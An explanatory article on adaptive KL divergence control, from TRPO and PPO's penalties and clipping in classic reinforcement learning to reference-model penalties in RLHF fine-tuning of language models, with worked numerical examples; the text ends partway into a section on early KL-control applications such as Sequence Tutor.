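# Adaptive KL control from classic reinforcement learning to language model fine-tuning

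## What is KL control, and which two divergences does it limit?

KL control is a group of reinforcement learning methods that limit how far training moves a model's behavior from some earlier behavior. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers use KL control when they train a language model to score well on a reward, because without a limit the score can rise while the text gets worse. The simplest version penalizes divergence, with a fixed coefficient, β, setting the strength of the penalty. Adaptive KL control instead raises β when the measured divergence is above a target the developer has chosen and lowers β when it is below.

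In this literature, "the KL" can mean either of two quantities. Step KL is the divergence between the model just before a training update and the model just after it. Reference KL is the divergence between the model in training and a frozen model, usually the one that training started from. Reference KL can still grow when step KL is limited, and many disagreements about "the KL penalty" arise because people mean different quantities.

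### Language models as policies

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. A language model is already a policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given some text. The product of the token probabilities is the probability of a whole response. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) treats OpenAI's GPT-2 this way: the prompt x is the situation, the response y is the action, and π(y|x) is the policy. A reward r(x, y) scores the response with a number. Most algorithms use the advantage, which is the reward minus the average reward that the current policy earns on the same prompt. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

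For tasks such as "write a good summary", nobody can write the reward down as a formula. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns it from people's choices instead. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the three stages behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models:

1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People wrote good responses to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
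2. Reward modeling. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. The difference between its scores for two responses represents the log-odds that a labeler prefers one to the other. This stage used about 33,000 prompts.
3. Reinforcement learning. The SFT model generated responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy to raise the scores.

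In the last stage, Ouyang and colleagues also penalized the policy at every token for diverging from the SFT model. This was meant to reduce overoptimization, which is training past the point where raising the score from the imperfect reward model (the proxy reward) starts to lower the quality a better judge would measure (the gold reward). Newer training often replaces the reward model with a verifiable reward, such as a unit test or a known answer, but keeps the same loop.

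### Divergence in nats

For two distributions P and Q over the same set of responses, the definition is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ).

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over responses drawn from P, of the logarithm of the response's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A divergence of one nat means that a response drawn from P is, on geometric average, about 2.7 times as probable under P as under Q. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero.

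A reference model might give the two possible answers to a question, "yes" and "no", a probability of 50% each, while the trained policy answers "yes" 90% of the time. The ratios of the policy's probabilities to the reference's are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, with logarithms 0.588 and −1.609. Weighting these logarithms by the policy's probabilities gives a KL divergence of 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609, or about 0.37 nats. Inverting the ratios and weighting by the reference's probabilities instead gives −0.5 × 0.588 + 0.5 × 1.609, or about 0.51 nats. The results differ because KL divergence is not symmetric, so it is not a true distance, though practitioners often call it one.

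The gap between the two directions widens as the policy moves away from the reference model. When the policy answers "yes" 99% of the time, KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.64 nats and KL(π_ref‖π) is 1.61 nats. As the probability of "no" approaches zero, KL(π‖π_ref) levels off at log 2, about 0.69 nats, while KL(π_ref‖π) grows without bound. The two differ because the distribution written first supplies the weights. KL(π‖π_ref) is large when the policy favors responses that the reference model would rarely produce, but a response that the policy has dropped adds almost nothing to it. KL(π_ref‖π) is large when the policy has dropped a response that the reference model often produces.

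The names for these directions vary between sources. In the usual convention, given in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026), forward KL puts the fixed distribution first, and reverse KL puts the distribution being trained first. Forward KL tends to spread a model over all the likely answers (mode-covering), whereas reverse KL often lets it settle on a few (mode-seeking). By this convention the standard RLHF penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), is a reverse KL, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls it that. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls the same expression the forward KL, so the formula is a safer guide than the label.

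The direction of the KL divergence matters little while the policy stays close to the reference model. In the yes-or-no example, the divergence between a policy at 55% and the reference model is 0.005 nats in both directions. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports that, for models with 8 billion parameters, penalties in the two directions gave similar trade-offs between reward and divergence. It attributes this to the runs staying at low KL, and suggests that the results might differ in long runs that move far from the reference model.

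### Step KL and reference KL

Algorithms limit step KL because they estimate advantages from responses generated by the old policy, π_old, and these estimates are reliable only for policies that behave much like π_old. The set of such policies is the trust region. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO, 2015) maximizes the estimated improvement subject to KL(π_old‖π_new) ≤ δ. PPO usually gets a similar effect from clipping, which removes the incentive to move an action's probability ratio outside a fixed range. The theoretical guarantee behind the trust region holds with the divergence taken in either direction, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes. After each round of updates, the new policy becomes π_old, so step KL starts again from zero.

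The limit on reference KL serves a different purpose and does not reset after each update. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for penalizing reference KL. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable.

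| | Step KL | Reference KL |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the policy with | Its own recent version, π_old | A frozen model, π_ref, usually the starting one |
| When the comparison model changes | After every round of updates | Never, or only between stages |
| Usual direction | KL(π_old‖π_new) | KL(π‖π_ref) |
| Main danger it addresses | An update too large for the data behind it | Exploiting the reward model; losing fluency or earlier skills |
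| Usual tool | Trust-region constraint or clipping | Penalty with coefficient β |

Many small updates can move a policy far from the reference. Suppose ten updates carry the yes-or-no policy from 50% to 90%, in equal steps of log-odds. No single step exceeds about 0.006 nats, and the ten step KLs sum to less than 0.05, but the reference KL at the end is 0.37. For small moves, KL grows with the square of the distance, so ten steps in one direction produce far more than ten times the divergence of one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that without a reference penalty, the reference KL of language models rose roughly with the square of the number of steps. They add that PPO's built-in limit on step KL slows this growth considerably. The limit does not, however, cap the final reference KL.

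Papers often blur the two quantities. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the same symbol, π_ref, for the old policy, the initial fine-tuned model or some other prior. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the reference penalty as a trust-region penalty, a term first used for step KL. Some methods also fall between the two. The method in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) works in rounds, and each round measures divergence from the previous round's policy instead of the first one. The paper notes that this effectively weakens the regularization. This is expected, since the penalty no longer counts divergence from earlier rounds.

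Many systems limit both divergences at once, and the two limits can conflict. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that each updated policy must then stay close to both the starting model and the current policy, and that the region satisfying both limits shrinks during training. They combine the two divergences into a single weighted penalty, which is mathematically the same as one penalty against a blend of the two models. On a helpfulness task, a judge model preferred the resulting responses to the starting model's 88% of the time, compared with 81% for standard PPO, and the reward at a given reference KL was also higher. These results suggest that the choice of comparison model can matter as well as the size of the coefficient.

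### Penalty, constraint and target

The standard penalized objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of divergence. If β is 0.2, another nat is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by at least 0.2. The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, so if every reward is multiplied by ten, β must rise from 0.2 to 2 to have the same effect.

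This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

The policy π* that maximizes the objective gives each response its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z(x), the sum of these products, so that the probabilities add up to one. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert calls π* the reward-tilted reference. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into KL(π‖π*) minus log Z(x), and log Z(x) does not depend on the policy. Maximizing the objective therefore means minimizing KL(π‖π*), which reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*.

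Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 90% and answer B a probability of 10%, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B.

- With β = 2, exp(1/2) is about 1.65. The weights are 0.90 and 0.165, so B rises from 10% to about 15%. The divergence is 0.015 nats.
- With β = 0.2, exp(5) is about 148. The weights are 0.90 and 14.8, so B rises to about 94%. The divergence is 1.96 nats.

If the reference model gives a response zero probability, that probability stays at zero for any β. The formula describes the best possible policy, and real training can fall short of it. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap after two million training episodes, but longer training largely closed it.

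A developer can also limit the divergence with a constraint, by maximizing the reward subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ Δ. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) explains why this leads to the same family of policies. The solution is again a tilted reference, with β replaced by the multiplier that brings the divergence to exactly Δ. In the example, a ceiling of 1.96 nats gives the same policy as a penalty coefficient of 0.2. The constraint lets the developer choose the divergence directly instead of choosing β and finding out the divergence afterwards.

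The third way to control KL is to set a target for it, and this method gives adaptive control its name. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training so that reference KL would settle at a chosen value, 6 nats for a task that rewarded vivid description and 10 nats for one that rewarded positive sentiment. Unlike a divergence budget, a target also makes the controller act when divergence is too low. In the two-answer example, a policy that always answers B is log 10, or 2.30 nats, from the reference model, which is as far away as any policy can be. A divergence budget of 3 nats would therefore have no effect, but a controller with a target of 3 nats would keep cutting β toward zero until there was no penalty left.

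### How far is a nat?

Figures such as 6 or 10 nats mean little without something to compare them with. Best-of-n sampling supplies a yardstick. It involves no training: draw n responses from the reference model, score them all, and keep the one with the highest reward. Stiennon and colleagues gave the divergence of this procedure from the reference model as

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

Suppose we rank all possible responses by reward and let u be a response's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Responses from the reference model are spread evenly along this scale, so their density is 1. The best of n responses has density n·u^(n−1), which is highest near 1. The logarithm of the ratio of the best-of-n density to the reference density is log n + (n−1)·log u. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm under best-of-n, where log u averages −1/n, so it equals log n − (n−1)/n.

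Choosing the best of 16 responses thus corresponds to about 1.8 nats, and the best of 1,000 to about 5.9. Once n is large, each doubling of n adds roughly 0.7 nats. The 10-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues used for sentiment is about as far from the starting model as choosing the best of 60,000 continuations.

Later work treats the formula as an upper bound. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, disproved the equality with a model that has two equally likely outputs. The true divergence for this model never exceeds log 2, while the formula keeps growing with n. They differ because extra samples add nothing once the best answer has appeared. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below one, which is plausible for long free-form text at moderate n but false for multiple-choice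 answers. Mroueh extended the bound to cases where several responses share a score, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses it in this form. The bound also depends on the direction of the divergence. With the reference model first, Mroueh's bound is n − 1 − log n, which for n = 16 is 12.2 nats instead of 1.8.

Policies with equal divergence can also differ in how much they have been optimized. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to reach a similar result, and they advise against using KL to compare different methods. A change unrelated to the reward can add nats without improving anything, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal and add very few nats. Divergence varied widely among the summarization policies of Stiennon and colleagues. Their best-of-512 policy was 5.2 nats from its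 supervised baseline. Three PPO policies with the same starting point and reward model ended at 3.8 nats with β = 0.10, 9.4 with β = 0.07 and 19 with β = 0.05, so halving β multiplied the divergence by five.

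## How did classic reinforcement learning limit policy updates, and how did the penalty become adaptive?

The methods for limiting step KL come from research on simulated robots and video games. In these tasks a policy chooses a long series of actions, such as how hard to turn each joint, and each action affects the next state. The return is the sum of the rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is usually just below 1, so later rewards count slightly less. An action's advantage is now the average return from taking that action and then following the policy, minus the policy's average return from the same state.

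### Why old data misjudges a new policy

Advantages are calculated assuming that the policy otherwise acts "as usual", which is no longer true once the policy changes. Suppose a robot chooses twice in a row between holding still and leaning forward. Leaning once earns 1 point, never leaning earns 0, and leaning twice makes the robot fall, for a total of −10. The old policy always holds still. Under that policy, leaning has an advantage of +1 at the first choice, because the robot will then hold still, and +1 at the second, because the robot has held still so far. A new policy that leans with probability p at each choice therefore seems to earn 2p. Its true return is 2p − 12p², because the robot leans twice and falls with probability p². At p = 5%, the estimate of 0.10 is tolerably close to the true return of 0.07. At p = 50%, the estimate is 1, but the true return is −2.

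Researchers call this kind of estimate the surrogate objective:

L(π_new) = J(π_old) + Σ_s ρ_old(s) Σ_a π_new(a|s) · A_old(s, a).

J is the return, A_old(s, a) is the advantage of action a in state s under the old policy, and ρ_old(s) is the discounted number of times the old policy visits s. The formula would be exact if it used the new policy's visits instead of ρ_old, but nobody has run the new policy yet. For very small policy changes, L and J rise and fall together, so L gives the direction in which to change the policy but not how far to change it.

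*Trust Region Policy Optimization* builds on several earlier attempts to decide how far each update should move the policy. Sham Kakade's natural policy gradient (2002) measured an update by its KL divergence rather than the change in the network's weights, since a small change in weights can alter behavior a great deal. The user still had to pick a fixed step size. In the same year, Kakade and John Langford proposed conservative policy iteration, in which the new policy acts like the old one with probability 1 − α and like an improved one with probability α. They proved that the true return falls short of the estimate L by at most an amount proportional to α², but the proof covered only such mixtures, which are unwieldy in practice. Relative entropy policy search (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010) limited the change in the joint distribution of states and actions, so it constrained both which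 states the policy visits and how it acts in them, but every update required a computationally intensive nonlinear optimization.

### TRPO's lower bound

"Trust Region Policy Optimization" (TRPO) extended the Kakade–Langford proof to any pair of policies. It measured the change between policies by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities in a given state, and defined α as the largest total variation in any state.

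1. Two policies at most α apart can run side by side on shared random numbers so that, at each step, they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α.
2. Until the first disagreement both runs pass through the same states, so the surrogate values that disagreement correctly. Its errors come from second and later disagreements, just as the robot fell only after leaning twice. This makes the error proportional to α².
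3. Summed over all future steps, the error is at most 4εγα²/(1−γ)², where ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action.
4. The square of the total variation never exceeds the KL divergence, so the largest KL in any state, KL_max, can take the place of α².

The result is a lower bound on the new policy's true return:

J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C · KL_max(π_old‖π_new), with C = 4εγ/(1−γ)².

Let M be the right-hand side. If the policy does not change, the KL term is zero and L equals J, so M(π_old) = J(π_old). An update that maximizes M therefore gives a policy whose M is at least J(π_old). The new policy's true return is at least M, so the return never falls. This holds only if the advantages are exact and the maximization succeeds.

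C is too large to use in practice. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 4 × 0.99 / 0.01², or 39,600. A change of α in the action probabilities can raise the surrogate by at most 2α/(1−γ), which is 200α, and α is at most the square root of the KL. The gain is therefore at most 200√KL, which exceeds the penalty of 39,600·KL only while the KL is below about 0.000026 nats. The theory supports only updates smaller than this, and training with them would take far too long.

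### How TRPO turned the penalty into a constraint

The practical algorithm follows the same reasoning but drops the constant. It maximizes L while keeping KL at or below δ, a limit the user sets directly. The limit applies to the average KL over the states that the old policy visited, because a separate limit for every state would be impossible to compute in large problems. Each update has five steps.

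1. Run the old policy and estimate the advantages from the results.
2. Compute g, the direction in weight space in which the surrogate rises fastest. Near the old policy, a change x in the weights produces a KL of about ½xᵀHx, where H is the matrix of the KL's second derivatives.
3. Find H⁻¹g, the direction that gains the most reward per unit of KL. H has a row and a column for every weight, so it is too big to store. The conjugate gradient method finds the direction using only products of H with a vector, and about ten are enough. Computing these on a tenth of the data costs about as much as computing g itself.
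4. Multiply that direction by √(2δ / gᵀH⁻¹g), which makes the approximate KL exactly δ.
5. Check the real surrogate and the real KL, and shrink the step until the surrogate has improved and the KL is within δ.

According to the *Trust Region Policy Optimization* page of OpenAI's Spinning Up tutorial, the first four steps alone amount to the natural policy gradient. The fifth, a line search, protects against errors in the approximations. Without it, the original experiments occasionally produced updates large enough to ruin the policy.

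Those experiments all used δ = 0.01, about 400 times the largest KL that the theory allows in the example above. The tutorial suggests 0.01 to 0.05. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) searched for the best limit on three simulated robots and found 0.04, 0.07 and 0.13. The best limit therefore has to be found by experiment, and it varies at least threefold between similar tasks.

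The TRPO paper compared its method with a natural gradient baseline that used a fixed penalty coefficient, tuned separately for each problem. TRPO instead fixed the KL and let the effective coefficient vary. Over five runs per task, both methods learned to balance a pole on a cart and propel a simulated swimmer, but only TRPO learned to make a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker move forward. The researchers also tried limiting the maximum KL instead of the average, but could do so only on the pole-balancing task, where learning was somewhat slower.

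Switching to an average KL with a generous δ removes the guarantee that the return never falls. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proved that an update with an average KL of at most δ lowers the return by no more than √(2δ)·γε/(1−γ)², where ε is now the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average advantage. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the permitted loss is 1,400. But a policy that loses at most 1 per step, discounted at 0.99, cannot lose more than 100 in total, so the bound rules out nothing. It becomes informative only when δ is below about 0.00005. The bound motivates TRPO but does not explain its steady progress at δ = 0.01, which is an experimental finding.

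### PPO's adaptive penalty

TRPO was also complicated, and it did not work with networks that contain random noise, such as dropout, or that share weights between the policy and the estimate of future reward. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) aimed for similar reliability using ordinary gradient steps, with several passes over each batch of data. One of their two proposals returned to the penalized objective that the theory had suggested, L − β · KL(π_old‖π_new), and adjusted β during training.

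The approximation from TRPO's second step shows why a fixed β is unreliable. If an update fully maximizes the penalized objective, its KL is gᵀH⁻¹g / (2β²). The numerator depends on how steeply the surrogate rises, which differs between tasks and changes as the policy improves. Multiplying every reward by ten, for example, makes the KL a hundred times larger at the same β. Schulman and colleagues therefore argued that a single β is unlikely to suit different problems, or even one problem throughout training.

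After each policy update, the adaptive rule computes d, the average KL divergence between the old policy and the new one, and uses it to set the penalty coefficient β for the next update. It halves β if d is below the target divided by 1.5, doubles β if d is above 1.5 times the target, and otherwise leaves β unchanged.

With a target of 0.01, β stays the same when d is between 0.0067 and 0.015. The trace below starts from β = 1. Its numbers are invented but follow the formula above, except that the surrogate becomes less steep before the fourth update.

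| Update | β in use | Measured KL | Compared with the band | β for the next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.144 | Above | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.036 | Above | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.009 | Inside | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.006 | Below | 2 |

The starting value of β hardly matters, because ten doublings increase it a thousandfold. But the rule adjusts β only after each update, so the policy keeps the first update in the trace even though its KL was 14 times the target. A single adjustment can also move the KL from one side of the target band to the other. In the formula, halving β quadruples the KL, while the top of the band is only 2.25 times the bottom. A fifth update at β = 2 would therefore have a KL of 0.024, the rule would restore β to 4, and the KL would alternate between 0.006 and 0.024 for as long as the surrogate stayed equally steep. Real updates stop well short of the maximum, so they should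 respond less sharply to β. Schulman and colleagues found that large misses were rare and that the algorithm was not very sensitive to the constants 1.5 and 2. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues used a related controller on reference KL.

### Clipping, and how the two compared

PPO's other proposal has no penalty and no feedback. Let r be the probability ratio, which is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's, and let A be that action's advantage. The clipped objective averages

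min( r·A, clip(r, 1−c, 1+c)·A ),

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1−c to 1+c with the nearest end of the range, and c is usually 0.2. Suppose the old policy chose an action with a probability of 20%. If the action turned out well, the objective rises as its probability grows to 24% and is flat beyond that. If it turned out badly, the objective rises as its probability shrinks to 16% and is flat below that. Once the objective is flat, that action no longer contributes anything to the gradient.

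The minimum lets the gradient correct an action's probability when it has moved the wrong way. If a bad action's probability has risen to 30%, perhaps as a side effect of learning about other actions, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the gradient pushes the probability back down. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) removed this correction by clipping without the minimum, and the method performed extremely badly.

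Schulman and colleagues compared the variants on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds per task and a million time steps per run. They scored each run by its average reward over the last 100 episodes, rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result on that task scores 1, and then averaged each variant's 21 scores.

| Limit on the update | Setting | Average score |
|---|---|---|
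| None | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | c = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping | c = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping | c = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive penalty | target 0.003 | 0.68 |
| Adaptive penalty | target 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Adaptive penalty | target 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Fixed penalty | β = 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Fixed penalty | β = 1 | 0.71 |
| Fixed penalty | β = 3 | 0.72 |
| Fixed penalty | β = 10 | 0.69 |

Having some limit made by far the largest difference. The score without a limit was negative because of a single task, a running robot called HalfCheetah, where training left the policy much worse than random.

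Adapting the penalty improved scores very little. The best target scored 0.74 and the best fixed β scored 0.72, a gap too small to mean much with three seeds per task and no error bars. The fixed penalty was also less sensitive to β than the argument for adaptation implies, since any β from 1 to 10 scored between 0.69 and 0.72 across all seven tasks. One possible reason is that the standard PPO code, as Engstrom and colleagues later documented, divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread. If these runs did the same, that step had already removed much of the variation in reward scale that a controller is meant to handle. The adaptive rule did remove the search for β. The user has to choose a target instead, but a target is in nats and keeps its meaning when the rewards change, and scores varied by at most 0.06 over a tenfold range of targets.

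Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.08 higher than the best adaptive setting, and Schulman and colleagues kept the adaptive penalty only as a baseline. Clipping was also easier to use because it takes a few lines of code, acts during the update instead of after it, and has no penalty coefficient to adjust. Wang and colleagues think the adaptive penalty fell behind because it is hard to find a way of adjusting the coefficient that works across tasks.

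The evidence for making clipping the default was nevertheless narrow. Clipping at 0.3 scored below the best setting of either penalty. Colletti and Holzinger (2026) review later studies in *KLip-PPO*. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents and recommended clipping over four other objectives, but they never tested the KL penalty on its own. Hsu and colleagues did test it, and found that it matched or beat clipping once they moved away from the usual robot simulator and bell-shaped action distributions. By then, open-source libraries had standardized on clipping, and the algorithms behind recent reasoning models inherited it.

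### Does clipping keep a trust region?

Clipping removes the incentive to push a ratio beyond the range but doesn't stop the ratio from leaving it. Engstrom and colleagues point out that every ratio equals 1 when an update begins, so the first gradient step is the same as it would be without clipping, and its size depends only on the learning rate and the steepness of the surrogate. Later steps can move a ratio further out because all the actions share one network. Wang and colleagues found that the largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost all their tasks, although the intended maximum was 1.2. For 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task, the gradient from the rest of the batch would push an out-of-range ratio further out.

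Even when the ratio stays within the range, the KL can be large, because the algorithm checks only the action that the policy took. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and the policy takes the first. If an update changes the other two to 59.9999% and 0.0001%, the first action's ratio stays at 1, but the step KL is 3.6 nats. Wang and colleagues proved that, with three or more actions, the KL can grow without limit in this way.

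*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) partly defends clipping. The improvement guarantee depends on total variation, and KL is used only as a convenient upper bound on it. If every action's ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, total variation could not exceed 0.1, but clipping does not ensure that all the ratios stay in that range.

In practice, well-tuned PPO keeps the average KL small. On a simulated humanoid, Engstrom and colleagues found that PPO's largest ratios consistently exceeded the clipping limit, while its mean step KL stayed within the 0.07 limit they set for TRPO. They traced much of PPO's advantage over TRPO to implementation details, such as reward scaling, network initialization and a learning rate that falls during training. When they added such details to TRPO, its score on the humanoid rose from 586 to 1,030, above PPO's 806. With clipping switched off and everything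 else tuned, PPO scored 831 on the humanoid, about the same as with clipping, and 2,867 on a two-legged walker, compared with 3,292 with clipping.

These results seem to contradict the −0.39 that Schulman and colleagues reported for training without a limit. The learning rate probably accounts for much of the difference. Schulman and colleagues used the same rate for every variant, whereas the rates from Engstrom's search were between 5 and 7.5 times smaller for the unclipped version than for ordinary PPO. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) supports this explanation, since unclipped PPO with a small learning rate kept its mean step KL low on all eight robot tasks tested. Updates need some limit, and a small learning rate can provide much of it. Wang and colleagues still maintain that clipping plays an essential part in keeping training stable, and the walker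 scores are consistent with that.

A fixed clipping range also lets likely actions gain much more probability per update than unlikely ones. With c = 0.2, an action at 60% can rise to 72% in one update, while an action at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. A KL limit of 0.01 would let the first rise to about 67% and the second to about 3.1%. *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues) shows how this imbalance can trap a policy on a worse action. In its example, three actions have rewards of 1, 0.5 and −50, and the policy starts by choosing them 20%, 60% and 20% of the time. Because the second action is more common and can move further each time, the expected probability of the best action falls from 20% to about 0.1% after six updates. The paper proposes deriving each action's clipping range from a KL limit, which gives unlikely actions a wider range. The same imbalance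 matters for language models, where most tokens are unlikely at any given point.

Colletti and Holzinger argue that clipping and the KL penalty are less distinct than this history suggests. They prove that a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample can reproduce the clipped gradient exactly, and on five robot tasks the two methods' training curves were indistinguishable. Each coefficient is zero until its sample reaches the clipping limit in the direction the advantage favors, then jumps to the value that cancels the sample's gradient. This value is negative for actions with a positive advantage, so the added term is hardly a penalty in the ordinary sense. Clipping thus removes the gradients of individual samples immediately, while PPO's adaptive rule changes a single β for the whole batch, one update later.

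### Where KL feedback survived

Heess and colleagues still used the adaptive penalty in 2017 to train simulated robots to run over obstacles. Later methods mostly used measured KL to control other parts of the algorithm. Some PPO code stops making passes over a batch once the step KL exceeds a threshold. Wang and colleagues proposed applying a limit to each sample, so that it stops contributing to the gradient once the KL in its state reaches δ. Their full method adds a KL penalty beyond that point, which pulls the policy back toward the limit.

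Another option is to adjust the learning rate and leave the objective unchanged. Schulman and colleagues did this in experiments with humanoid robots that had to run, steer and get up off the ground. They tuned the learning rate to a target KL with a rule similar to the one for β, lowering the rate when the measured KL was too high and raising it when it was too low. They did the same for one of the baselines they compared with PPO. This method directly controls the learning rate, which does much to determine how far an update goes, according to Engstrom's results. It also combines easily with clipping, which acts on individual actions while the learning rate controls the average change.

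*Trust-PCL* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) calculates the penalty coefficient β in advance instead of correcting it afterwards. It penalizes divergence from a slowly moving average of past policies, which lags about 100 training steps behind the current one, so the quantity it limits lies between step KL and reference KL. The best policy under such a penalty is the tilted distribution of the previous section, with each episode's probability multiplied by exp(R/β), where R is the episode's total reward. Trust-PCL can therefore estimate that policy's KL for any β from the rewards of episodes already collected. It uses the last 100 episodes to search for the β that yields the desired KL.

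The calculation assumes that rewards are not discounted, that the environment has no randomness, and that training reaches the best policy. The experiments did not meet all these assumptions, and the method does not correct β if the real divergence differs from the intended one. Nachum and colleagues still matched or beat TRPO on six control tasks, with an average reward of 7,057 against 4,344 on HalfCheetah, though they report the best four of five runs. Training became less stable as they raised the permitted divergence, and eventually the reward fell.

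The most careful study of how to adjust a penalty during training concerns safety costs instead of KL. In safe reinforcement learning, a robot must earn reward while keeping some cost, such as collisions, below a limit. The usual method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. After each iteration, it adds K·(cost − limit) to λ, where K is a constant, and keeps λ from falling below zero. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identified this as integral control, because λ holds a running sum of past errors. Such a controller tends to oscillate. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The penalty is then too strong, and the cost drops well below the limit before λ comes back down. PPO's rule for β is a crude relative of this controller. It adds log 2 to log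 β, subtracts log 2 or does nothing, and the size of the step doesn't depend on how far the KL is from its target or how the KL is trending.

Stooke and colleagues added the other two terms of a standard industrial controller, known as PID for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = K_P · (current error) + K_I · (sum of past errors) + K_D · (latest rise in cost),

again with a floor of zero. The proportional term responds to a violation at once and fades as soon as the violation ends. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before it reaches the limit. In tests with simulated robots that sought goals among hazards, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of values for K_I. Raising K_I alone also removed it, but λ then swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward. The derivative term prevented the initial overshoot.

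Like β, λ and every controller setting depend on the scale of the reward. In the same paper, Stooke and colleagues addressed this by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. Training then ran almost identically with rewards at a tenth, one and ten times their original size. It is less certain whether the extra terms help in general. In *Saute RL* (2022), the PID method served as a baseline on other tasks and performed no better than a standard multiplier method built on TRPO, even after significant tuning.

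## How did a penalty against a fixed reference model enter language model training?

The penalty on KL divergence from a fixed reference model comes from control theory, where researchers introduced it to make hard problems solvable. Others later applied it to neural networks that generate melodies, molecules and dialogue.

### KL control before language models

Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, considered systems that move at random from state to state when nobody steers them. A controller may replace these passive probabilities, p, with other probabilities, u, but each step then costs

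q(x) + KL(u‖p),

where q(x) is the cost of being in state x. In Todorov's simplest example the system is a fair coin, and heads costs 1 while tails costs nothing. Leaving the coin alone costs 0.5 per toss on average. Forcing it to land tails every time removes that cost but adds a KL cost of log 2, or 0.69. The best choice is to let heads come up 27% of the time, for a total cost of 0.38.

In general, the best u multiplies each next state's passive probability by exp(−v), where v is the expected future cost from that state, and rescales the results to sum to one. This formula removes the need to search through possible actions and makes the equation for the future costs linear. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, Todorov's method recovered the shortest path lengths about five times faster than standard dynamic programming. Todorov used the KL term to make the problem easier to solve. The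 term also ruled out physically impossible moves, because a transition with zero passive probability keeps a probability of zero.

In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) named these "KL control problems" and applied the divergence to whole trajectories. The best distribution over trajectories is the passive one multiplied by exp(−total cost) and normalized. This is the tilted reference of RLHF, with costs in place of rewards and β equal to 1. Kappen and colleagues concluded that finding the best control is the same problem as statistical inference, and solved block-stacking puzzles with standard inference algorithms.

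### Melodies, molecules and chatbots

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, replaced the passive dynamics with a neural network trained on data. They trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs, but its own melodies wandered and kept repeating notes. They then froze one copy as the reference and trained another by reinforcement learning to follow rules of music theory, maximizing

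E[r]/c − KL(π‖p).

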